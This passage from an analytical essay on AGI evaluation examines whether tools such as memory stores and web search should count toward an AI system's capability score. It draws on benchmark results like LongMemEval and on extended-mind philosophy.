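Tools can also narrow the spread of people's scores. With a computer, nearly everyone might get between 18 and 20 questions right. A system that got 17 would be near the bottom of the human range, and one that got 20 would be near the top. Both DeepMind frameworks compare systems with people by percentile, so three questions could change the result a lot. The tester would need harder questions to tell skilled people apart.

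### Whether both sides need the same aids

Burnell and colleagues say that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools the AI is expected to use. This prevents the most obviously unfair comparisons, but one side may still benefit more from the tools. Given the same library and the same hour, a model might read hundreds of pages while a person reads thirty. A tester who wants to compare their judgement could give the person more time. A tester who wants to know which of them an employer would choose should probably keep the one-hour limit, because employers pay partly for speed.

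Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a test of accounting should let the accountant use a spreadsheet and the AI use its code interpreter, even though the tools differ.

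AI tools make this approach harder because anyone with a computer can now ask a chatbot for help. If people in the baseline may consult the system under test, they can copy its answers, and the system may never outperform them by much, however capable it becomes. If they may not use AI at all, the baseline describes a way of working that many people have abandoned. The date of the baseline also matters, because people's scores rise as their tools improve, and an unchanged AI could fall below human level. A tester can deal with this by reporting when the baseline was measured and exactly which AI tools people had.

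### Borrowed competence

The main objection to grading the whole system is that its competence can come from outside sources. For example, a program could forward each question to a panel of experts and return their answer. Judged only by results, it might outperform almost any individual, even though it can do hardly anything itself.

Supporters of whole-system grading can exclude this case without giving up their position, because they want to know what AI can do and the experts are people. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction in their table of levels, which lists Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, as general but not AI. The Charter's requirement of autonomy would also rule out the panel.

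Databases and programs are harder to exclude, because they can be parts of an AI system. Burnell and colleagues raise the objection against their own proposal. They write that if a system searches the internet for historical events, the test no longer measures its memory of history. They also compare crediting a model for its harness to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

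One reply is that a system can borrow only what somebody has already prepared. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. A database of answers is little help with a task that nobody anticipated, so a system that succeeds at one must be doing some of the work itself, for example by breaking the task into parts and choosing a suitable program for each. This reply is good if the new tasks are unfamiliar, but less persuasive for history questions, most of which somebody has already answered online.

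Another reply is that users often don't care where an answer comes from. A patient who needs the right dose of a drug may even prefer a system that looks it up. This is a good reason to allow search when testing medical usefulness, though the result wouldn't show how much pharmacology the model knows.

Burnell and colleagues suggest considering tools separately for each cognitive test. That is sensible, but it brings them closer to their opponents. If testers switch off search whenever they measure knowledge, they are following much the same rule as the AGI Score's tests for made-up answers. The suggestion also leaves some odd cases. If a developer puts a complete encyclopedia inside its system, the articles should apparently count as the system's knowledge even though the same articles on a website would not, because the encyclopedia is a built-in module and the framework applies regardless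 of how memory works.

A tester can avoid some of these choices by running the test twice. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a controller that regulates AI agents, distinguishes two kinds of test. A profile of the complete agent measures how capable it is, while paired runs measure one component's effect by switching it on and off and holding everything else constant. With search as that component, a tester could give the system full credit and still report how much of its score disappears without search.

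### Systems that lose their tools

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) goes further and makes the loss of tools part of the test. Reynolds bases his account of intelligence on the homeostatic property cluster, an idea from the philosophy of science. A species is one such cluster. Its members share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is likewise a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under strain. When stress weakens someone's working memory, for example, they may rely more on what they already know. An AGI test should therefore check whether abilities support one another and persist.

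Reynolds distinguishes between using tools for compensation, which extends an ability the system already has, and for contortion, which replaces a missing one. He proposes testing a system with all its aids, then with damaged aids (such as a database with 30% of its entries corrupted or missing), and then with none. In his hypothetical example, two systems both score 80% on retrieval with everything working. One falls to 45% with damaged aids and 20% with none, so its aid was a contortion. The other falls only to 70% and then 65%, so its aid was compensatory. He would base a system's score on its results with damaged aids or none.

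He also proposes a measure of durable learning, called dCSI. The tester teaches the system a set of items T and scores it immediately, then tests it again in new sessions after 24, 72 and 168 hours, without tools. If D is the set of delays, then

dCSI = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/|D|) Σ_δ min(1, score_t,δ / score_t,0)

This is the average share of the original score that the system keeps. If it scores 0.8 on an item at first and 0.4 on every later test, its result for that item is 0.5.

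Reynolds combines this measure of durable learning with two others, also scored from 0 to 1, for how well the system's pattern of strengths persists and how well it corrects errors. The overall index is the cube root of their product, so a low score on any one lowers the index. A system with 0.9 on the other two measures and 0.2 on durable learning gets about 0.545. If durable learning is zero, Reynolds substitutes a small positive number, typically one in a million, and the index falls to about 0.01. A model with fixed weights could therefore have an excellent memory store and still score near zero.

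The account allows tools but gives full credit only for abilities that remain without them. Testers without access to the model's weights can therefore still measure how much a system's competence depends on its tools. The account also leads to testable predictions, for instance that among systems with equally high scores, the more stable ones will do better in deployment. The paper reports no experiments, and its thresholds and example scores are illustrative.

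People might fail this test as well. An accountant who multiplies long numbers perfectly with a calculator might get almost none right in the same time without one. The calculator would then be a contortion by Reynolds's thresholds. Reynolds says people can still function when their tools break, only less efficiently, but that depends on the tool and the deadline. How often the tool breaks also matters. An accountant's calculator hardly ever fails, so we learn little about the accountant's ordinary work by taking it away. A tester interested in reliability could damage each tool about as often as it fails in practice.

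### Who sets the tool rule

The choice of rule can benefit whoever makes it. A developer whose model fails without search has a reason to call search part of the system, and a rival has a reason to disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes five criteria for judging a definition of AGI and an audit to examine such interests. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, what outside checks exist and who may revise the rule.

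The framework is neutral between the bare model and the whole system, but it calls for testers to specify what a phrase such as "better than the average human" means, including which people, which tasks, and what access and effort each side has. One of its criteria also requires testers to set the threshold in advance and apply any changes only to later results. This would stop a developer from adding search to the definition of its system after a failed test, or a critic from banning search after a successful one. The Charter gets a middling mark on all five criteria, while Levels of AGI does better on generality and autonomy. The paper's author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so we don't yet know whether other people would give the same marks.

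An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why certification matters. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the companies announced in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. An independent panel of experts would verify OpenAI's declaration that AGI had arrived. A panel that applied the Charter's wording would have had to decide for itself how to treat tools, and its choice could have determined when those rights ended. In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

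## Long-term memory with and without a memory store

Long-term memory storage is the only domain of the AGI Score where the ban on tools applies to every point. GPT-5 earned none of the domain's ten points, but it could plausibly have earned six with a database of notes.

### The storage test

Hendrycks and colleagues define storage as the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. The tester shows the AI something new, such as a limerick or a set of faces with names. After the AI has spent some time on other activity, the tester opens a new session, with external tools off, and asks about the material. If the original material were still in the context window, the exercise would test working memory instead.

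Of the ten points, four are for associative memory (linking unrelated things), three for meaningful memory (keeping the gist of events) and three for verbatim memory (reproducing information exactly).

| Group | Item | Points | Example | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Cross-modal association | 2 | Hear a voice and name the speaker | 48 hours |
| Associative | Personalization | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder | A week |
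| Associative | Procedures | 1 | Clean a dataset by a method the user taught | A week |
| Meaningful | Story recall | 1 | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story | 48 hours |
| Meaningful | Movie recall | 1 | Explain why a character acted as they did | 48 hours |
| Meaningful | Episodic context | 1 | Summarise last week's conversations | A week |
| Verbatim | Short sequences | 1 | Repeat a phone number | 48 hours |
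| Verbatim | Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order | 48 hours |
| Verbatim | Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram | 48 hours |

The delays are measured in experience rather than clock time. The appendix specifies "48 hours' worth of experiences" but not how much text that is. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would get through 720,000 words, or nearly a million tokens, in 48 hours and about 3.4 million tokens in a week. At that rate, 48 hours of experience would nearly fill the context window of a model such as Claude Fable 5, and a week's worth would exceed it.

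The grader also decides what counts as remembering for most items. For a set of words, though, at least 90% of the words the AI lists must be correct, and it must list at least 90% of the set.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero

With fixed weights, a new session and no tools, GPT-5 had nowhere to keep what the tester showed it. It would have failed even if the tester had opened the new session after ten seconds. Apart from a lucky guess, any model with fixed weights would do the same, so a grader could have predicted the zero from the rules alone. The domain therefore cannot show progress between models of this kind, since even a much better one from 2026 would score zero.

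The ban could be clearer. Its only example of an external tool is internet search, and it doesn't mention databases of past conversations. The authors would probably exclude such databases too, given what they write about retrieval.

### How a memory store answers a question

One of the personalization examples shows what a store has to do. A user tells an assistant that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155. A week later she asks for her body mass index, which depends on her height and weight. A typical store handles this in five steps.

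1. *Write.* The software saves something from the first conversation. It may keep the whole transcript, or a model may extract a short fact, such as "weighs 160 lb", with the date.
2. *Index.* A separate model converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. *Search.* The software converts the new question in the same way and looks for the closest entries. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the question's list q and an entry's list e:

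   sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. *Insert.* The harness places the best few entries in the context, next to the question.
5. *Answer.* The model reads the entries and works out the index.

*LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark of memory in chat assistants, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and reading. It reports better results from cutting long sessions into smaller pieces, adding extracted facts to the index and using any dates in a question to narrow the search.

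### Where a store fails

As in compaction, the software has to select what to save before anyone knows the question, although a store has more room. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a store that held raw records of web pages, descriptions of events and notes on strategy. When the raw records were removed, leaving only the descriptions and notes, accuracy on questions about details of the pages fell from 66% to 29%.

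A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact was missing from the store or the search failed to find it. *WhenLoss* (2026) compares seven memory systems to separate these two kinds of loss. It uses LongMemEval because that benchmark labels the conversation turns that contain each answer, so a researcher can check whether the relevant turn was saved to the store.

Similarity search can also miss a relevant note when nothing in the request resembles it. If the user asks for an email to her partner, for example, the search may not return a note about her preference on Oxford commas. The AGI Score requires the AI to apply such preferences unprompted. The harness can avoid this problem by inserting every preference into every session, but the list takes up more of the context as it grows.

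Outdated facts cause a different kind of error. Entries for 155 and 160 pounds are about equally similar to a question about body mass, so the search may return either or both. The system must delete the old entry or recognise which is newer. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a correct answer must not rely on memories that later events have made invalid. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests actions instead of answers, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves its environment in the right final state. An agent would fail if it could recite a customer's new address but sent the parcel to the old one.

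Some knowledge is also hard to write down. A note that Anna has a low voice and speaks quickly is not enough to tell her apart from five similar speakers. The judgement that people gain from months in a job, which LongMemEval-V2 is designed to measure, may be hard to write down too.

### Results when the history fits in the context window

The original LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 115,000 tokens spread over dozens of sessions. According to *RecMem* (2026), some questions ask for a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned once, while others depend on a preference or on a fact that has since changed. The benchmark also includes questions that the history doesn't answer, which the system should decline to answer.

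A history of this length fits in a modern context window, so researchers can compare using a store with giving the model the whole history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) made this comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model scored 66.6% with the whole history in context, 65.6% with StateMem (the paper's own store), and 59.4% with Mem0 (an existing system). A smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored 58.0% with StateMem and 56.6% with Mem0.

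Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-point gap between StateMem and the full history could be due to chance. Written reasoning was also turned off, which may have lowered all the scores. The Mem0 result is useful because the people who measured it did not build Mem0, although they were comparing it with their own system.

Published scores tend to be higher. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives a range of 68% to 85% for memory systems, drawn from research papers and vendors' reports. The results come from different models and versions of the benchmark, so the difference does not show that vendors exaggerate. But it is a good reason to compare a store with a baseline from the same study instead of a headline figure from another.

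Researchers disagree about whether a store helps when the history fits in the context window. *MemMachine* (2026), which presents another memory system, cites results from LoCoMo, a benchmark with conversations of 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, where systems with stores did better than models given the full conversation. The paper's explanation is that models attend poorly to the middle of a long input, whereas a store supplies only the relevant parts. This finding is compatible with the DeepSeek result if some models read long inputs better than others. Neither suggests that a store is necessary at these lengths.

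The benchmark also covers only part of storage as defined in the AGI Score. As *Beyond Recall* notes, every correct answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can retrieve a phone number or last week's plans, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a procedure or work out how a person thinks from many small examples.

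### Results when the history is too long

Longer histories don't fit in a model's context window. For LongMemEval-V2, an extreme case, Wu and colleagues collected records of AI agents doing tasks on customised websites, including a shop, a forum and an office management system. The smaller version has 100 records for each group of websites, about 25 million tokens in all, and the larger has about 500 records and 115 million tokens. Even the smaller version is 25 times the size of a one-million-token context window.

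The 451 questions cover what a colleague would learn by using these sites for some time: where things are, how pages change, how to complete common tasks and which problems keep coming up. Some questions contain a false assumption that the system should notice.

The memory system receives the records one by one. When a question arrives, it returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the model Qwen3.5-9B answers from it. Since the answering model stays the same, differences in the score come from the memory system.

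| Memory system | Accuracy, 25M tokens | Accuracy, 115M tokens | Seconds per search, 25M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Similarity search over page records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same, with notes on each record | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 |
| AgentRunbook-R, which searches three kinds of entry | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26.9 |
| Codex searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177.2 |
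| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with a guide to the files | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108.3 |

The researchers built the two AgentRunbook systems themselves. The score of 1.3% without memory may be an error, because the scores for the separate categories imply about 3%. It is also low partly by design, since the annotators kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the records. Even so, when the researchers later tested strong models without the records, the best scored only 14.1%, so a score of 70% is mostly due to the memory system.

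The choice of store matters almost as much as having one. Codex had the same records as the simple similarity search, but it could also open files, follow up on what it found and search again. Its accuracy was 27 points higher on the smaller version, and it took about three minutes per question. Reporting only that a model "had memory" therefore leaves out much of what determined the result.

The weakest results are on "gotchas", recurring problems that an experienced worker knows how to avoid. In each question, an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and asks for help. On the smaller version, AgentRunbook-C answered 48% of these questions correctly and Codex 59%. Better search might not help much. In a separate test, Codex received only the records that contained the answers, and it got 90% of all questions right but only 52% of the gotchas. This suggests that the system can have the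 relevant records and still fail to see how they apply. The evidence is thin because the scores imply that there are only 29 such questions. A stronger model might also do better.

### Learning by changing the weights

The alternative to a store is to keep training the model. A developer turns the new experience into training text and measures how badly the model predicts it, a quantity known as the loss, L. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss:

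θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

The weights that would store a new memory also hold everything else the model knows. Training on a narrow set of new examples can damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A small step size protects the old knowledge but may leave a new fact unlearned, especially one the model sees only once, such as a phone number. Developers can mix old examples into the training, or train a separate adapter and leave the main weights unchanged. If the memories are private, each user needs their own adapter, because a change to the shared weights would affect everyone.

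Weight updates and memory stores therefore have nearly opposite strengths. A memory store can reproduce a phone number perfectly but can describe a voice only in words. Weight updates are an indirect way to store a phone number, but they might teach a model to recognise the voice or make it better at a family of tasks.

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott suggested durable weight updates as one way to close the storage gap, which they considered the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They quoted Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as saying that a model might update its weights while it works through a context. These were expectations about research, and they reported no system that had passed a storage test this way.

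LongMemEval-V2 cannot measure how much has changed since then, because its answering model is fixed and the memory system has to supply evidence as text or images. A system that had stored its knowledge of the websites in its weights would need to write out that knowledge for another model to read. To compare the two approaches fairly, a tester would have to give each system the same experience, let it answer the questions itself, and then check whether it had lost any older abilities.

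### Rescoring GPT-5 with a text store

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the tool rule could matter. Suppose GPT-5 had a text-only store that worked perfectly, and the tester counted it. The system might then earn the points for personalization, procedures, story recall, episodic context, short sequences and sets. These are six of the ten storage points, and they would raise the total from 57 to 63.

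Suppose the tester also allowed web search in the test for made-up answers. If search brought GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA below the required 5%, the system would earn the four points for that test, raising its total to 67.

Assuming a perfect store is generous, since the best systems above still miss at least a quarter of the questions on LongMemEval-V2. Many of those questions are much harder than repeating a phone number, but even for the easy items, the store must retrieve one entry from a week's worth of others. The set item is also only partly text, since one of its examples is a slideshow of images.

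Ten points is a modest change on a scale of 100. It looks modest partly because the AGI Score is an ordinary average, so a zero in one domain can lower it by at most ten points.

### A total that penalises weak domains

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this way of adding up the score. Reasoning depends on working memory, he argues, and learning depends on durable storage, so strength in one domain should not make up for the absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of generalised means. If s_i is the score in domain i, as a percentage, and there are n domains, then

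AGI_p = ( (1/n) Σ max(s_i, ε)^p )^(1/p) for p ≠ 0

AGI_0 = ( Π max(s_i, ε) )^(1/n)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, at p = 0 the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, these are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati then averages AGI_p over the whole range from −1 to 1:

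AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp

AUC stands for area under the curve. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a small positive constant, ε = 10⁻⁶, much as Reynolds does in his index. Fourati describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, but his table gives 16%, which comes from converting the scores to fractions between 0 and 1 before applying the floor. Applying the same floor to percentages, as the formula is written, gives about 10%, and using no floor gives 0. The result for a system that scores zero in a domain therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

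The following table applies the geometric mean, without a floor, to the 57-point profile. (Fourati used the earlier 58-point version, which makes little difference.)

| GPT-5 with | Storage | Memory retrieval | Ordinary total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 0 | 4 | 57 | 0 |
| A store that earns one point | 1 | 4 | 58 | 48.5 |
| The text store | 6 | 4 | 63 | 58.1 |
| The text store and search | 6 | 8 | 67 | 62.2 |

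The first storage point raises the score far more than the next five combined. A system that could only save and repeat short sequences would go from 0 to 48.5. Fourati noticed a similar effect when he raised GPT-5's storage score to 30% in a simulation, and he took this to show that small improvements in the weakest domain can greatly improve overall coherence. But saving phone numbers in a text file would hardly make GPT-5 more coherent. His measure is calculated from the domain scores with no rule about tools, so a memory store counts as much as biological memory.

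His averaged coherence score would also rise, from 24% to about 58% with the text store and to about 62% with search as well. This weakens one of his arguments for the score, which is that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. A store of past conversations would probably more than double the coherence score without changing the puzzle results, so the match seems to depend on the ban on tools.

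A domain's score can also hide zeros. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning despite a zero for adapting to rules that change without warning. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within the domain, the reasoning score fell to 19%. The text store's 60% also includes zeros, for cross-modal association, movies and designs. If a tester took the geometric mean of the nine storage items, the score would still be zero. The geometric mean was supposed to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses, but its result depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities, and the rule on tools affects it much more than it affects an ordinary average.

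### Which items a store satisfies

If we ignore the ban and consider only the task descriptions, a text store is enough to earn three of the ten points. Two are for reproducing short sequences and sets of words that the tester presented. A store can do this exactly after any delay, which most people can't. The third is for episodic context. A dated log of conversations can show what the user discussed and in which order, provided the system saved everything and the search works.

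A store can satisfy only the wording of the criteria for another three points, which cover stories, procedures and personalization. The story item is supposed to measure whether the AI kept the gist of what it read, but a system with the full text on file can reread it after the tester asks the question, and may have retained nothing from the first reading. A system can follow a stored procedure correctly every time without getting better at similar tasks. A preference that the harness inserts into each session will affect the answers, but the system is following a standing instruction and may not have learned anything from the corrections that led to it. Some users won't care about these differences, but they matter to a tester who treats the storage score as evidence that an AI can keep learning. That tester might award only the three outright points, for a total of 60.

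With the text store, the model still misses four points. Two are for linking names with faces and voices, although a text store could handle one of the paper's examples, which involves only written biographies. The other two are for remembering a film and redrawing a design. A store that kept images and recordings might help the model earn some of these points, and the one in LongMemEval-V2 already keeps screenshots. But the model would still have to match a new recording of Anna's voice to an old one, which tests its hearing as much as its memory.

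## Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Under the AGI Score's rules, a phone number in a database doesn't count as something the AI remembers, because the database is an external tool. The rule assumes we know where the AI ends and its tools begin. Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary for people, who keep some of what they know in notebooks and do some arithmetic on calculators.

### Otto's notebook

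In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's mind can include things outside their body. They describe two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

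Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her. They think that saying Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook is as needlessly complicated as explaining Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her own memory.

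This argument relies on what philosophers call the parity principle, which is that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. According to measurements they cite, players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen with a button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape instead, we would probably count that as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to exclude the button.

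The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is that an outside process, such as the work of a calculator that someone always carries, can be part of that person's thinking. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that an outside record can be one of the person's beliefs. The first claim applies to an AI's code interpreter and the second to its memory store, so a tester could accept one and reject the other.

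Clark and Chalmers don't think that every notebook is part of a mind. They list four features that make Otto's case persuasive:

1. *Constancy.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. *Access.* He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
3. *Trust.* He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

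In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers treat it as crucial that a person uses the tool regularly, can easily access the information in it, and trusts that information. They are less sure that the person must also have consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering.

### Depending on a tool without including it

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a causal connection to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician may be unable to work without her pencil, but the pencil doesn't do any thinking. Similarly, any model would score zero without electricity, yet nobody considers the power station part of the model's intelligence. So if a model's score collapses without a tool, the system depends on the tool, but that doesn't make the tool part of the system.

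Supporters of Clark and Chalmers can reply that the parity principle concerns what a thing does, not just what it is connected to. Otto's notebook, unlike a power station, holds information that guides his actions. Adams and Aizawa think this is still not enough. In their view, a thought has meaning by itself, while ink on a page has meaning only because people use it as a sign.

This is a serious objection to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but it does little to support testing the bare model, because philosophers also disagree about whether anything in a neural network has meaning by itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If a model's weights have no meaning of their own, Adams and Aizawa's standard excludes both the weights and the database.

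Robert Rupert, another critic, argued in 2004 that people can rely heavily on tools without the tools being part of their minds. This explains Otto's walk just as well and requires no new theory of where minds are located. Rupert also pointed out that human memory has features notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it, while a notebook preserves both words equally well. A single science of memory covering both brains and notebooks would therefore explain little.

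Some supporters of the extended mind accept that a notebook differs from human memory. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of the theory, in which outside tools matter because they complement the brain instead of copying it. An alien that remembered all words equally well, unlike a human, would also still seem to have a memory. But this reply weakens the original argument, because if the notebook doesn't have to resemble human memory, supporters of the theory need some other way to decide which tools count as part of a mind.

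Rupert later proposed that a mind is a set of abilities that persist and work together on many tasks. The bare model may fit this description, because developers put the same model into many products with different tools. A product that always comes with the same memory store, and uses it for almost everything, might fit it too. So even a critic of the extended mind could have a reason to grade some systems as a whole.

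### How far a mind could extend

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, his local library or the whole internet might be too. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers use their four conditions to limit it, but they still suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs.

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott would rather ask what belongs to a particular cognitive system than what belongs to a mind. When a model searches the web, he suggests, the system might include the model, its calls to the search engine and at least the pages it opened, but not the rest of the internet. This is a sensible way to describe one run of a test, but it is less useful for choosing what to grade on an AGI scorecard, because what counts as part of the system would change with every question.

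### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply given in the rulebook, and passes it back. The people outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker, but the man doesn't understand any of it.

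The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system (the man, the rulebook and his notes) may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some philosophers answer that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in the same head, which the man couldn't detect by examining his own thoughts.

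The systems reply is useful to people who want to grade tool-augmented systems, because it shows that the failure of one part doesn't prove the failure of the whole. If the man took a Chinese exam without his rulebook, he would score zero, and we would learn very little about the room from his score. But the reply shows only that a whole could have an ability its parts lack. It gives no reason to think that a particular model with a particular database has such an ability.

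Searle's argument doesn't support testing the bare model either. It applies to all programs, with or without tools, so if it succeeds, the bare model doesn't understand Chinese any more than the room does.

### The four conditions applied to AI

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for a person's beliefs, so the conditions need some adjustment for AI. Nobody knows whether a model can consciously endorse information, as one condition requires, so a tester can ask instead whether the system itself accepted the information and saved it for that reason. Readers who would rather not attribute beliefs to AI can speak of extended computation, as Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) suggest in *ChatGPT, extended*.

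| Component | Constancy | Access | Trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes, during one answer | Yes | Usually | Usually, since the model wrote it |
| Context window | Yes, until the session ends or compaction removes something | Yes, but worse for long inputs | Depends on the text | Only for some of the text |
| Private memory store | Depends on how often the system consults it | Depends on the search | Usually | Yes, if the model chose what to save |
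| Shared database | Depends on the job | Depends on the search | Often | Mostly no |
| Open web search | Usually no | Partly | No, for a careful system | No |

Chain of thought has the strongest claim to be part of the model's mind. Every new token depends on the text before it, so the model necessarily consults its own reasoning. It may reject an earlier step, but Otto can also cross out an entry in his notebook. The main doubt is whether the reasoning lasts long enough, because some harnesses delete it after each answer or move. Trott reports a suggestion that chain of thought resembles working memory, which seems a better comparison than Otto's notebook.

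The context window is a mixed case because it can contain the model's own remarks, a user's instructions and a contract the user has just pasted in. The model's own remarks have a good claim to count as part of its mind. The model can easily access the contract, but it never endorsed it and may be about to criticise it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a person believes the contents of a page before reading it, and leave the question open.

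A private memory store is the closest match to the notebook, but it fails on constancy if the assistant often answers without checking it. Access is also debatable, because the quickest searches on LongMemEval-V2 missed many answers and the most accurate ones were slow. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit someone with a belief she struggled, and often failed, to retrieve. Past endorsement depends on how information is saved. A model that decides to record a user's new weight has in some sense accepted the information, but no such decision is made when software files every transcript automatically.

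Whether a shared database counts as part of an AI agent's mind depends mainly on the condition of past endorsement. Suppose an airline's AI agent checks the booking records on every call and acts on whatever it finds. The records could match Otto's notebook on constancy, access and trust, but other people and programs wrote most of them, so the agent may not have endorsed them earlier. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary. A tester who drops the condition may have to count the records as part of this agent and every other agent that uses them.

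Open web search has the weakest claim to be part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions for a person, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting. An AI agent may easily be the first two, but a careful one shouldn't automatically trust web pages. A gullible system would therefore have a better claim to include the web in its mind than a careful one, and it would be odd to score it higher for that.

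These verdicts nearly reverse the AGI Score's rules, which ban memory stores from the storage tests but allow web search for current affairs. Anyone who accepts the four conditions has more reason to allow the private store than the search. Hendrycks and colleagues never claimed to base the published rules on a theory of the extended mind, so this mismatch doesn't refute them.

### Who starts the search

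Smart and colleagues tested the comparison with Otto on a real system. They built Digital Andy, a GPT-3.5 model that answers questions about the work of Andy Clark, who co-wrote *The extended mind*. They divided 58 of his publications into 7,931 paragraphs and stored them in a database. For each question, an app found the 20 most similar paragraphs and placed them in the prompt. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the prompt included these paragraphs.

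The paper concludes that the database was probably not part of an extended system, because the model never decided to consult it. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy only receives the paragraphs the app retrieves. Since the app receives the question, runs the search and calls the model, it might make as much sense to call the model part of the app. A footnote attributes this view to the lead author and says the co-authors don't all agree about its importance. The problem largely disappears in newer systems, where the model requests the search itself.

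There is good reason to doubt that this matters, because people don't decide to retrieve most of their memories. A smell reminds them of a holiday, or a name comes to mind when they see a face. If automatic recall counts as memory inside the head, the parity principle gives us no reason to require a deliberate decision outside it. The rule would also be awkward for testers, because two assistants with the same model and database could give identical answers, yet one would lose its memory points because its software searched the database automatically.

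The disagreement shows that an AI system may lack an obvious centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human thinking remains centred on the organism, even when it includes things outside the body. An AI system has no organism, so a tester has to choose as the centre either the model, which writes the answers, or the harness, which calls the model and runs its tools. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of basic human nature. That supports letting people in a human baseline use their usual tools, but it doesn't establish what an AI consists of.

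### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect this distinction. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when an object floats in the air during a puppet show, they stare at it longer, as if surprised. They seem to know that objects fall, but they can't control their hands well enough to show it.

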